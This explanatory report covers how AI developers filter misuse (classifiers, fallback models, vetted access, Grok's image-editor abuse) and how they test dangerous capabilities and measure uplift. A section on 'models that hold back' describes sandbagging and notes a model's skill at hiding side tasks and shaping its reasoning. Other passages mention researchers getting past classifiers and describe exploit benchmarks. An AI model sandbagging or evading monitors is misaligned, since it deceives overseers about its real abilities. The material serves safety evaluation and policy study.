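This classifier is useful because a flagged conversation is about 190 times as likely to be harmful as one picked at random. But only one in 100,000 conversations is harmful to begin with, so only about 0.2% of flagged conversations are harmful. For half the flags to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one harmless conversation in 105,000. What the developer should do with a flag therefore depends on how bad the harm is and how serious the consequences of a mistake would be.

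If the developer blocks every flagged conversation, it turns away 50,000 honest users to stop 95 dishonest ones. That could be a mistake if the 95 want to write fake parcel notices, but well worth it if one of them could start an epidemic. In Anderljung and Hazell's terms, the filter removes 95% of the harm and 0.5% of the value, which gives a targetedness ratio of 190. The filter is worth having if the total harm from misuse is more than 1/190 of the total benefit from good use.

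That result holds if the flagged conversations are of average value and the loss is spread evenly. In practice, false flags cluster. If all 50,000 came from 100,000 conversations with biologists, the biologists would lose half their conversations, but other users would notice no problem and the overall average would still be 0.5%.

A product can send flagged requests to a weaker model instead of refusing them. If the weaker model's answer keeps 80% of the value, each false flag does only a fifth as much damage as a refusal. But attackers get the weaker model too, so this works only where that model cannot do the dangerous part or reliably refuses to. It makes sense for requests to design a new virus, but little sense for phishing emails, which weak models already write well.

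Human review is the most discerning response, and by far the slowest. At five minutes each, 50,095 flags take about 4,200 hours. If the 10 million conversations all happened in one day, the developer would need about 600 reviewers working seven-hour days, who would mostly be reading the private conversations of innocent people. A second classifier makes the job manageable. Say it keeps 95% of the correct flags and 1% of the false ones:

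| | Harmful conversations | Harmless conversations |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 9,999,900 |
| After the first classifier | 95 | about 50,000 |
| After the second classifier | about 90 | about 500 |

Reviewers now have about 590 conversations to read, which takes around 49 hours, and roughly one in seven is harmful. However, adding the second classifier means missing another five harmful conversations. The example is also optimistic, because it assumes that the second classifier won't make the same mistakes as the first. Both may well wrongly flag a virologist's questions.

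Developers can catch some of these errors by looking at the whole account. One flag in a year of conversations about recipes and holiday plans is probably a mistake. But the virologist will trigger flags every working day, as a careful attacker might, so the developer needs to know who the user is to tell them apart.

### Claude Fable and Claude Mythos

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic combined most of these measures in one release. It had restricted an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, to a small group of organisations that defend important software, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws. The model's successor came in two configurations with the same weights. The public got Claude Fable 5, which has extra classifiers, while the earlier group got Claude Mythos 5, which lacks the cybersecurity classifiers.

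Fable's new classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts to copy the model's abilities and some work on building rival models. When they flagged a request in the Claude apps, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user saw a notice. Flagged requests through the API got a refusal by default, but developers could choose to have Opus answer.

A fallback model has to be weak at the particular task the developer is worried about. For hacking, falling back to Opus 4.8 greatly reduced what users could do. When Anthropic tested the models with safeguards off on writing attacks against part of the Firefox browser, Mythos 5 produced a working attack in 88.4% of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. The newer Opus 5 later succeeded in 52.4%. That higher score may be why the company moved Fable's biology fallback to Opus 5 but kept Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity.

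Anthropic at first blocked almost all biology in Fable 5. Its tests suggested that the model could significantly help well-resourced groups develop weapons, and the company could not yet separate that work precisely from medicine. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating the components of snake venom that make a victim's blood pressure crash. The company chose to start with a broad block and narrow it later because waiting for a better classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months.

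Users immediately noticed that the safeguards blocked some harmless requests. When a reporter for Business Insider's *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026) asked about the types of cancer and how misinformation about cancer spreads online, Fable handed over to Opus. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* described a backlash from AI researchers. Anthropic had expected complaints and acknowledged on launch day, in Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026), that this blocking would happen at first.

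Anthropic said that fewer than 5% of sessions had a fallback. That figure includes requests the company meant to catch, so it is not a false-alarm rate. It is also an average over all users, most of whom never ask about viruses or software flaws, so a biologist could have run into the block in nearly every session.

Anthropic soon made the classifiers stricter in one respect. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The government's order of 12 June followed. In Anthropic's tests, every other model it tried could produce the same exploit code, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The company still trained a new classifier, which blocked the researchers' technique more than 99% of the time, and restored access on 1 July. The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding.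 If Anthropic's comparison is right, this inconvenienced honest programmers in order to block help that attackers could easily get elsewhere.

Anthropic has a better argument for deliberately blocking some harmless requests, which it calls a "safety margin". If an attacker gets slightly past the classifier, what they reach is still within the margin and probably harmless. Anthropic made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A wide margin is a sensible way to release a model before its classifier is precise, provided the developer then narrows the margin.

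In August, Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier by rewriting the rules it learns from to describe harmless uses in more detail, then retraining it. Anthropic reported that biology fallbacks from Fable to Opus fell by about 85% in its tests. The classifier now lets through most questions about lab results, symptoms and schoolwork. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus, so Fable remains unsuitable for professional biology research. Even when Anthropic offered discounted plans to academic laboratories, it kept biologists and chemists on Opus models, according to its *Expanding support for scientists*.

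In September Anthropic changed the cybersecurity rules. Fable 5.1 may look for flaws in source code, the form in which programmers write software. It may not write attacks that exploit those flaws, or search for flaws in compiled programs, the form in which software usually reaches customers. Anthropic reasons that defenders tend to have the source code of their own software, while attackers often don't. This is a good example of a specific rule because a classifier can distinguish source code from compiled programs. The rule will still block some defenders, such as a hospital that wants to check a program it bought.

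Anthropic expected the new rules and classifiers to cut cybersecurity interventions in Claude Code, its programming tool, by around 60% per session. Some of that drop comes from allowing work the company used to forbid, so it doesn't measure accuracy alone. A drop of 60% or 85% also doesn't show what share of the remaining flags are correct. Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards still trigger more often than Opus 5's.

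The same release gives a rough idea of how much the safeguards reduce coding performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding by AI agents, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the software blogger paddo (2026) attributes this 5.1-point gap, on tasks unrelated to hacking, to the safeguards. That is plausible, since the models have identical weights and Anthropic acknowledges that the interventions probably lowered Fable's scores. Chance may also account for some of the gap, since the company gives a standard error of 3.5 to 4.5 points for each model on a related science test.

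The design had settled by November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same two configurations, Fable and Mythos. Organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through two verification programmes.

### Who gets the stronger version

OpenAI reached a similar design in a different way. In February 2026, with the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, it began a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber. OpenAI redirected risky-looking requests to an older model. People doing legitimate security work could verify their identity to regain full access, and companies could apply for a whole team. In April, OpenAI added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version trained to refuse security work less often, and said it would extend the programme to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams.

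Anthropic began with selected organisations and then opened applications, and in September it was still limiting Mythos 5.1 to a set of US organisations. OpenAI let individuals in early through identity checks. This works better for someone like a freelancer who maintains a small but widely used program, who can show a passport but would never appear on a list of critical companies. However, proof of identity is little evidence of what someone intends. Selecting organisations allows a closer look at each one, but it leaves out many of the schools and small hospitals that most need the help.

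Vetting can greatly reduce false alarms. In the example above, suppose that 40,000 of the 50,000 false flags come from professionals whom the developer can verify and exempt. That leaves 95 correct flags and 10,000 false ones, so about one flag in 106 is correct instead of one in 527. But if one of the 100 harmful users also passes the check, or steals a vetted user's account, the classifier no longer stops them. Vetted users therefore still need some monitoring, even if the developer blocks them less. When Anthropic relaxes its biology safeguards, it leaves its other safeguards in place.

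### Grok's image editor

Fable's designers worried about rare misuse that is hard to recognise. A few months earlier, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, had released a feature that people often misused in obvious ways.

In late December 2025 the social network X, which xAI owned, added a button that let users edit pictures with xAI's chatbot, Grok. It worked on photographs posted by other people and did not require the consent of the people in them. Users could also reply to a post and tell Grok what to change, and Grok would publish the result in the same thread. Many users asked Grok to put women, and sometimes children, into bikinis or transparent clothes.

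The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok produced on X over 11 days from 29 December. It estimated that about 3 million of the 4.6 million were sexualised and that about 23,000 of those appeared to show children. The group counted pictures of people in swimwear and did not examine the users' requests, so its total includes some images that involved no misuse. The New York Times separately estimated that Grok had posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days.

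xAI responded in stages. On 9 January 2026 it limited image generation and editing through Grok's account on X to paying subscribers, while the separate Grok app remained open to others. On 14 January X announced that it had stopped the account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, for subscribers as well. It also said it would block the creation of such images in places where they are illegal. The fix was incomplete. When Reuters reporters tested Grok with photographs of themselves and colleagues in the days after that announcement, it produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests, often after they had told it that the person did not consent. In a second round in late January it did so for 29 of 43.

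xAI already had a written rule against pornographic depictions of real people, but the product did little to enforce it. Charging for the feature was an account check, which makes users easier to trace but leaves the ability in place. A limit on the feature itself would have done much more. xAI could have let people edit only their own pictures, asked the original poster for permission, or refused to undress anyone in a photograph. It could also have kept the results private until it knew how people were using the button.

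False alarms were no obstacle either. If the campaign group's estimate is roughly right, about 65% of the images were sexualised, so a classifier for such images would have been right most of the time. As with DeepNude, a restriction would have barely affected honest users. If testers had spent a day trying to misuse the button before release, they would very likely have found the problem.

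## How does a developer find out what harm a model could help with?

Severe misuse is harder to test for than misuse of Grok's image button, because nobody can ethically build a biological weapon or shut down a hospital's computers to find out whether a chatbot would help. NIST lists this ethical limit among the main difficulties of measuring misuse, along with a shortage of people who know how such attacks work. Developers therefore break a harmful project into smaller tasks and test the model on safe substitutes for some of them.

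### Writing a threat profile

NIST advises developers to start forecasting how a model could be misused before they train it. With no model to test yet, they can study "proxy models", similar models already in use, to learn how people have misused them and how much the models helped. If a weaker model already helps criminals with a task, developers need to test the new one for it. These forecasts are unreliable because extra training data and computing power usually improve a model, but developers can't tell in advance which abilities it will gain. When a forecast is uncertain, NIST suggests testing more often during training and preparing more safeguards.

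The developer then writes its threat profiles, each of which records the actor, the chain of tasks, the harm, and what the model could contribute to each task. The same ability may need several profiles. For example, a criminal gang and a foreign intelligence service could both use a model that finds software flaws, but the gang may want quick payments from hundreds of small firms, while the intelligence service may want to go unnoticed in one ministry for years.

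In a simple profile for fraud, the actor is a gang of four people with little technical skill, and the harm is that pensioners lose their savings to messages that appear to come from a bank.

| Task | What the gang can already do | What a model might add |
|---|---|---|
| Find phone numbers | Buy a stolen list | Little |
| Write a convincing message | Copy one from an earlier fraud | Better grammar, more languages |
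| Persuade the people who reply | Handle a few conversations each | Hundreds of conversations at once |
| Move the money | Pay people to lend their bank accounts | Little |

To estimate marginal risk, the harm a model would add, a developer needs to know what people can already do without it. For example, a gang of four scammers can copy a good fake message, so testing whether the model can write one would reveal little. Testing whether it can keep up a deceptive conversation would be more useful, because four people can talk to only a limited number of victims.

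To estimate how likely and serious each harm is, the developer needs facts about the world as well as the model, such as how many people want to commit the crime, whether they can get the materials, and how well society can defend itself. NIST recommends drawing on real cases and expert opinion, and using numbers where possible.

### How much one easier step matters

A harmful project might have four steps, all of which must succeed. The table gives the chance that someone completes each step after completing the ones before it. Multiplying the four chances gives the chance that the whole project succeeds.

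| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Whole project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing tools | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5% |
| New model helps with step 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.5% |
| New model makes step 2 certain | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 2.5% |
| New model helps a little with every step | 0.75 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 2.5% |

A model that raises the chance of success at step 2 from 0.2 to 0.6 triples the overall chance of success. But the project still fails 98.5% of the time, largely because nine out of ten people who reach step 4 fail there. Even a model that guaranteed success at steps 1 to 3 would raise the overall chance only to 10%. If step 4 requires getting a controlled material, guarding that material may protect people better than anything the developer does to the model. NIST likewise warns that existing controls on physical materials may affect the real risk much more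 than the model does.

Small improvements at every step can be as dangerous as a large improvement at one. A model that makes each step one and a half times as likely to succeed adds as much risk as one that makes step 2 certain, but no test of a single step would show a large gain.

A rise in the success rate from 0.5% to 1.5% is more alarming when more people try and when each success does more harm. If 200 people try, the expected number of successes goes from one to three. If another 200 people try because of the model, it goes to six. Six successes would be far more serious if they were attacks with a biological weapon, which could kill a great many people, than if they were frauds, which the police could deal with.

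The measured increase in risk also depends on the baseline. If a rival's model already raises the chance of success at step 2 to 0.5, people have a 1.25% chance of overall success without the new model, and the new model adds only 0.25 percentage points. This comparison is fair to the developer, but it can hide a large change over time. Four releases in a row could each raise the step 2 chance by 0.1, taking it from 0.2 to 0.6. Each would add only 0.25 percentage points and look harmless, but together they would triple the risk.

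Developers can guard against this by also keeping a fixed baseline. When Anthropic asks experts to rate a model's help with weapons, for example, the lowest score means the model gave no useful information beyond textbooks and simple web searches.

Estimates of a weapons project's chance of success are mostly guesswork. The scheme is more useful for deciding which steps to test, and for checking whether a model's high score on one of them would make much difference to the project's chance of success.

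### Cheap tests first

Once a developer has a model to test, NIST suggests starting with inexpensive automated tests, such as a set of questions that a program can mark. If the model does badly, it probably lacks the ability being tested, and the developer can stop there. If it does well, or the result is unclear, the developer moves on to slower and more realistic tests.

Running written tests before more realistic ones makes sense because knowledge is necessary for most harmful projects but rarely enough. A model that cannot answer written questions about growing a virus is unlikely to guide a novice through it, but one that answers them all may still be unable to help work out why the cells died. NIST notes that cheap tests may suggest a danger that more realistic tests do not confirm. A developer can therefore clear a model on a low score, but needs to look more closely to find out whether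 a high score reflects a real danger.

For biology, a developer might begin with written questions, which take minutes, and then give the model a long task, such as planning a whole procedure with software tools. Specialists could then spend several days working with the model. Finally, the developer could run a trial comparing people who have the model with people who do not. Anthropic may skip such trials for a model no more capable than its best existing ones, because the result is unlikely to change its assessment.

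NIST also recommends testing during training, after training, and again once the model is part of a product. Early tests give warning of a dangerous ability while there is still time to prepare. Later tests can catch abilities that come from the product. For example, a model that can write an attack might also be given a tool for running it.

### Getting the model's best performance

A low score rules out a dangerous ability only if the testers got the model to perform as well as it can. To elicit that performance, NIST advises them to improve the instructions, fine-tune the model for the task, and build "scaffolding", software that lets the model do things like run code and keep notes.

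Even a crude method can raise a model's score on a test of harmful abilities. Anthropic ran Claude Mythos 5.1 in two ways on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks on software. In the first, the model worked until it stopped on its own. In the second, a program prompted it to keep trying whenever it stopped early without a complete attack, which any attacker could think of doing. The model's average score was 11.80 out of 16 in the first version and 12.61 in the second.

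Refusals can also make a model look less capable than it is. A model that refuses half the questions in a virology test will score badly even if it could answer them correctly, and someone with a jailbreak may get those answers. Developers therefore often test a helpful-only model, a version without trained refusals or other safeguards.

For much of its biology testing of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used a helpful-only version from an earlier point in training. Even this version occasionally refused risky tasks or did them poorly. Anthropic also suspects that some of the model's weaknesses, such as poor scientific judgement, were worse in this version. If so, the experts who tested it had a slightly worse assistant than an attacker might get from the finished model. Anthropic does not think this changes its conclusions, but says it modestly reduces its confidence in them.

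Leaked test questions have the opposite effect. If the questions and answers are on the internet, the model may learn them in training and score well without being able to solve a new problem. In a misuse test, this error overstates the danger, which is safer than understating it but can lead a developer to restrict a model unnecessarily. NIST tells developers to keep test material out of the training data and to measure any overlap. Using unpublished material is the surest protection. For two of its biology tests, Anthropic worked with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics and used genetic sequences that nobody had published.

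Attackers may also try harder than testers, and NIST asks developers to allow for this when they interpret a score. If a model completes a hacking task in 10% of attempts, an attacker who runs it 20 times has an 88% chance of at least one success, assuming the attempts are independent. This is a serious problem in hacking, where the attacker often knows at once whether an attack has worked, but less so in biology, where checking each attempt may take weeks in a laboratory.

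In one of the tests with Dyno, Anthropic partly accounted for the extra effort a user might put in. It gave Mythos 5.1 eight graded reports on an earlier model's attempts, raised the time limit from two hours to 24, and let it process twice as much text. The model did better on every measure with these changes, but a government weapons programme could let it work for months rather than 24 hours.

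### Thresholds for biological and chemical weapons

A developer also has to decide what result would count as dangerous. Several companies set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which they require stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* describes how to choose one. Google identifies the main foreseeable ways that a model could lead to severe harm, then works out the smallest set of abilities the model would need to do so.

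Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which involve different actors:

- CB-1 concerns people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. A model reaches it if it could significantly help them make or obtain, and then use, a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. This threshold covers known weapons.
- CB-2 concerns well-resourced teams that want to develop a new weapon. A model reaches it if it could replace the rare experts whom such a team would otherwise have to recruit.

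Anthropic used five automated tests for Mythos 5.1. For each, it had chosen a score that it would consider notable.

| Test | Relevant to | Notable score | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan how to acquire a dangerous virus, from start to finish (two tasks) | CB-1 | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Answer virology questions that include images | CB-1 | 0.221, the experts' average | 0.58 |
| Design DNA fragments that evade suppliers' checks and assemble into a virus | CB-1 | Meet all five criteria for all 10 viruses, by at least one method | Met all five for one virus |
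| Predict how well unfamiliar RNA sequences perform, and design better ones | CB-2 | Above the 75th percentile of human participants | Passed |
| Predict whether altered shells of a harmless virus will assemble | CB-2 | Better than a specialised protein model | Passed |

The model did well on most of the CB-1 tests. Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident that any model has reached CB-1, but it had already treated weaker models as if they had, so it did the same here. This is a sensible way to handle doubt because the safeguards apply without waiting for proof of danger.

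Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2, even though it passed both of the relevant tests. Dyno had given the same RNA task to 57 people from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology. At least one of the model's eight attempts beat the best human at predicting how the sequences would perform.

But designing a sequence is only one part of developing a weapon, and Anthropic regards these tests as early indicators. It gave more weight to the judgment of experts who had worked with the model. These experts found that the model rarely had new ideas, went along with weak plans, and made mistakes that only a specialist would notice. The model had become very good at one step of the four-step project, while other steps remained hard. Anthropic still gave Mythos 5.1 stronger biology safeguards than its weaker models.

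Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 does not reach CB-2 is difficult to check because no particular score would have reversed it. Anthropic had already described its CB-2 verdict on Mythos 5 as "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. Mythos 5.1 was slightly better, and Mythos 5.2, released in November, improved modestly again. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with the latest verdict but wants Anthropic to say how high a result would change it. Mowshowitz also doubts that this method will catch a sudden jump in ability in advance.

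This criticism is fair, because a company can use expert judgement and still write down beforehand what the experts would have to find. The threshold can also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an update to the threshold for new weapons among the recent changes to the company's policy.

### Thresholds for hacking

Anthropic divides the risk from hacking into two tiers. A Tier 1 model gives meaningful technical help with known methods of attack but still needs people to complete a large operation. A Tier 2 model can carry out an entire operation by itself, invent new methods and adapt to keep its access. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1 but said the model was getting closer to Tier 2.

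Three of the tests behind that conclusion show how much the results depend on where the model starts. Anthropic ran all of them with the safeguards off.

- *Firefox.* The model received details of known crashes in an old version of the browser and had to turn one into a working attack. It succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts, or 98%. The test used only the part of Firefox that runs a web page's code, without the barriers that would help contain an attack in the real browser.
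- *ExploitBench.* The model received 41 known flaws in the equivalent part of Google's Chrome browser, with several protections switched on. It gained the ability to run any code it liked in 222 of 410 attempts, or 54%.
- *OSS-Fuzz.* The model had to find a flaw without hints and then develop an attack, starting from about 830 entry points in 228 open-source projects. It found some kind of flaw in 78.7% of attempts, but earned the top mark on only 17 targets.

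These numbers are not strictly comparable because the programs and scoring differ. But the model nearly always succeeded when it started from a known crash in a weakly protected program, and seldom succeeded fully when it also had to find the flaw. In the OSS-Fuzz test, it was no better than Mythos 5 at finding flaws but was better at turning them into attacks. Mythos 5 earned the top mark 13 times.

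None of these three tests requires the model to choose a victim, move through a company's network or avoid detection. A fuller set would cover those tasks too. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of the tests companies report, describes one set of eight challenges covering reconnaissance, making and using tools, and operational security, which includes staying hidden.

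OpenAI reached a more serious verdict on GPT-6 Astra, which it released two days after Mythos 5.1. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is the first OpenAI model to meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI says that, given suitable tools and access, Astra can find previously unknown flaws and invent attacks that work on many strongly defended systems, without needing human direction at every stage.

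Before the release, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that, based on a few days of internal tests and the opinions of experts, it could not rule out this level of ability. Like Anthropic with CB-1, it warned people without waiting to be certain.

The different verdicts may reflect a difference between the models. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. Astra also scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn 869 known flaws in a wide range of software into attacks. But the companies also define their thresholds differently. Anthropic's Tier 2 requires a model to carry out a complete operation, while OpenAI's description of "Critical" focuses on finding and exploiting flaws. A model could plausibly meet OpenAI's threshold and fall short of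 Anthropic's.

Comparing scores from different companies can also mislead. Anthropic ran ExploitBench with safeguards off, and warns that its results may not be comparable with those from models tested with their normal safeguards on. A developer's choice of software and time limit can change a score too. For ExploitGym, Anthropic reports separate results for two-hour and six-hour limits.

Google adds a warning level below its main threshold. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary of Google's document, records that Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is older than Google's current Gemini 4, reached the "alert threshold" for hacking but not the "Critical Capability Level". A warning level gives a developer time to prepare, which is valuable when abilities improve faster than safeguards.

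### Tests that have become too easy

When models score close to the maximum, a test is "saturated" and can no longer show which model is more dangerous. Anthropic has dropped a hacking test called CyberGym for this reason. It will probably drop its Firefox test next, since a model that succeeds 98% of the time has almost no room to improve its score.

The virology questions have a similar problem, even though no model is near full marks. Opus 5, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 all scored between 0.55 and 0.59, more than twice the experts' average. Anthropic would learn little from a slightly higher score about whether the model could help a novice in a laboratory.

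These cheap tests were meant to rule out a dangerous ability in models that lacked it. The best models now score too well to be ruled out, so developers have to rely more on slow and expensive work with experts, or assume that the ability is there. Harder automated tests would help, but few people have the expertise to write them. MCNAIR, which published an outside review of the CB-2 decision on Mythos 5.1, noted that the newest automated CB-2 test it knew of dated from May 2026.

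Some tests also measure the wrong thing. Anthropic plans to retire the DNA test because it doubts that a good score means the design would work. The test's automatic marking can pass a design that would not produce a working virus and reject one that might.

Anthropic raises the broader concern that short tests of particular skills may miss the risk from general improvements that make all biological research more productive. Similarly, a model that helps a little with every step can add a lot of risk without standing out on any test.

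### Models that hold back

A model might also underperform on a test on purpose, which researchers call "sandbagging". It might recognise the test from its artificial setting or familiar format, then refuse to answer or make mistakes that it would not make for a real user. The developer would then see a low score and conclude that the model was safe.

Helpful-only training removes many open refusals, but the model may still perform below its ability. To check for this, testers can compare its score on dangerous tasks with its score on harmless tasks of similar difficulty. If a model writes excellent laboratory plans for a vaccine and poor ones for a dangerous virus, the poor plans may not reflect its full ability. Testers can also read the reasoning that the model writes before it answers.

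Anthropic found no sandbagging when it monitored Mythos 5.1, but the model was among the best it had tested at controlling what its written reasoning contained and at completing secret side tasks without detection. Anthropic considers this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. In its August risk report, Anthropic also acknowledged that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, though it was discussing whether models might act harmfully on their own.

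For now, under-elicitation is probably a more common cause of misleadingly low scores than deliberate sandbagging. Because either can happen, a high score shows that a model has an ability, but a developer needs further evidence before concluding from a low score that the model lacks it. Developers can get such evidence by comparing test results with what people have actually done with similar models, as NIST advises.

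### Few tests for everyday misuse

The thresholds leave out most of the misuse that people already experience. The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's framework has misuse thresholds for weapons of mass destruction, hacking and harmful manipulation. Neither Google nor Anthropic has a separate threshold for fraud or harassment.

There is a reasonable argument for this, but only for tasks that are already easy. Fraud does less damage per case than an epidemic, and testing whether a new model can write a scam message is pointless when older models can do it too. But a model that could run a whole fraud, from the first message to the final payment, would greatly increase what a small gang could do.

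The closest test in Anthropic's system card covers influence campaigns, in which the model tries to manipulate people on a large scale. A helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range for Anthropic's Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and the targets were simulated. Those are good reasons to distrust the score, but the model may still be able to run such campaigns.

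Anthropic tests how its models respond to a wider range of harmful requests, including requests that endanger children. In these tests, Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did. But the tests measure whether the safeguards work, not how much a fraudster could achieve by getting past them.

A better test of how much a model could help the gang that targets pensioners would measure how many deceptive conversations the model could manage at once and how often people believed it. A program can count the conversations, but the developer would need human volunteers to find out whether people would believe the model.

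## How much does a model add to what people can already do?

Automated tests show what a model can do by itself, but the danger of misuse also depends on what people can do with its help. Researchers measure this with uplift trials, in which some people attempt a task with a model and others without one. Few trials have been published, and most of those were small. In the largest, held in a biology laboratory in 2025, models did not clearly help beginners finish the work. But similar models helped beginners a great deal on computer-based biology tasks.

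### How an uplift trial works

An uplift trial resembles a trial of a new medicine. Suppose researchers want to know whether a model helps beginners grow cells in a dish. They recruit 200 beginners and randomly choose 100 to get the model. If people chose for themselves, those who picked the model might also know more science, and nobody could tell whether the model or that knowledge had helped them.

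The other 100 people are the control group. They can use the internet, because a criminal without a model would still have search engines, textbooks and videos.

The task is a safe stand-in that needs similar skills, such as producing a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one. Markers should not know which group produced each result, since those who expect the model to help may grade the group that had it more generously.

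If 10 people in the control group succeed and 15 people with the model do, the uplift ratio is 1.5. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend this ratio as the main measure of how much a model could help someone do harm:

*U* = performance with the model / performance without it.

A ratio of 1 means the model made no difference. The ratio allows comparisons between tasks that are scored differently, but it can mislead when success is rare. A rise from 0.1% to 0.3% and a rise from 20% to 60% both give a ratio of 3, so researchers should publish both rates as well.

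If nobody in the control group succeeds, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues would treat this as a warning that the model has made a harmful task possible for people who could not do it before. That is sensible for a large trial but risky for a small one, where the control group may have no successes by chance. If 6.6% of beginners can do a task unaided, a control group of ten will have no successes about half the time, and a single success in the group using the model would then make the ratio infinite.

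Vaccaro and colleagues also want every trial to include a test of the model working alone. Suppose people score 20 alone, the model scores 60 alone, and people with the model score 50. The uplift ratio is 2.5, but these people would have done better by copying the model's answers. Someone with more practice could probably score higher with the same model, so the trial has underestimated what the model could add.

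The stand-in task, a safe task used in place of a dangerous one, is the weakest part of any uplift trial. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest rating tasks on features such as the expertise, materials and time they require, then checking whether results on one task predict results on similar ones. They would accept a stand-in that predicts only just over a quarter of the variation. Because the check needs results from both tasks, researchers can do it only with pairs of safe tasks, and have to assume that the pattern also holds for dangerous ones.

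### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of hands-on work, held in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The Frontier Model Forum, one of the funders, advised on the design but had no authority over it.

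The participants had five tasks: measuring tiny volumes of liquid, keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a virus, and measuring a quantity of RNA. Together, these tasks resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless, and the researchers kept the materials for the tasks separate so that they would not combine into anything dangerous. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

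All participants took a four-hour course on using language models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 people to use models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The first group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with no safety classifiers running. For the control group, the researchers blocked AI tools on both the network and the devices. Two couriers collected the samples, which were mixed across both groups before staff who did not know who was in which group tested them.

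Hong and colleagues decided in advance to judge the trial by how many people completed all three core tasks: cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The uplift ratio was therefore 0.79, meaning the group with models did slightly worse.

The people with models did better on several smaller measures. In cell culture, 68.8% of them succeeded, against 55.3% of the control group, a gap just short of statistical significance. They also succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This suggests that models helped people get started and get further, though few in either group finished.

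Because there were so few complete successes, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks. They estimated that access to models makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% credible interval (the range that probably contains the true figure) of 0.74 to 2.62. They had not planned this analysis, so it deserves less weight than the main result. It is still the best single estimate from the trial, and it suggests that models help modestly, though the uncertainty is large.

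Several things may have limited the benefit. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it. Two in five people with models never uploaded an image for a model to analyse. People who used models more did no better at cell culture than those who used them less.

In the DNA task, the models also frequently produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with models sent in their first requests for materials sooner than the control group, but were no quicker to request the right ones. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that incorrect advice was frequent. They conclude that a lack of "tacit knowledge", the skill that comes only from practice, was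 not the only barrier. This matters for predicting what newer models will do, because a developer can correct bad advice much more easily than it can give a novice practical skill.

### Why "no significant difference" does not mean safe

Hong and colleagues tested whether people with models did better at the core tasks and got a P value of 0.759. If models made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to models about 76% of the time, so the result is not evidence of uplift. But a trial that is too small can miss real uplift.

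A trial's power is the probability that it will detect an effect of a given size. Hong and colleagues planned for 90% power, assuming that 18.8% of people would complete the core tasks without models and 40.4% with them. In a separate survey, subject experts and skilled forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. All of them greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed. There were only nine successes in total, so luck had a large influence on the result. Three more in the model group would have raised the uplift ratio from 0.79 to 1.38.

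The table shows roughly how many people a trial needs in each group if 6.6% succeed unaided. It assumes the common two-sided test, which looks for a difference in either direction, at the 5% significance level.

| What the model really does | Success rate with the model | People per group for 80% power | People per group for 95% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles success | 13.2% | 320 | 530 |
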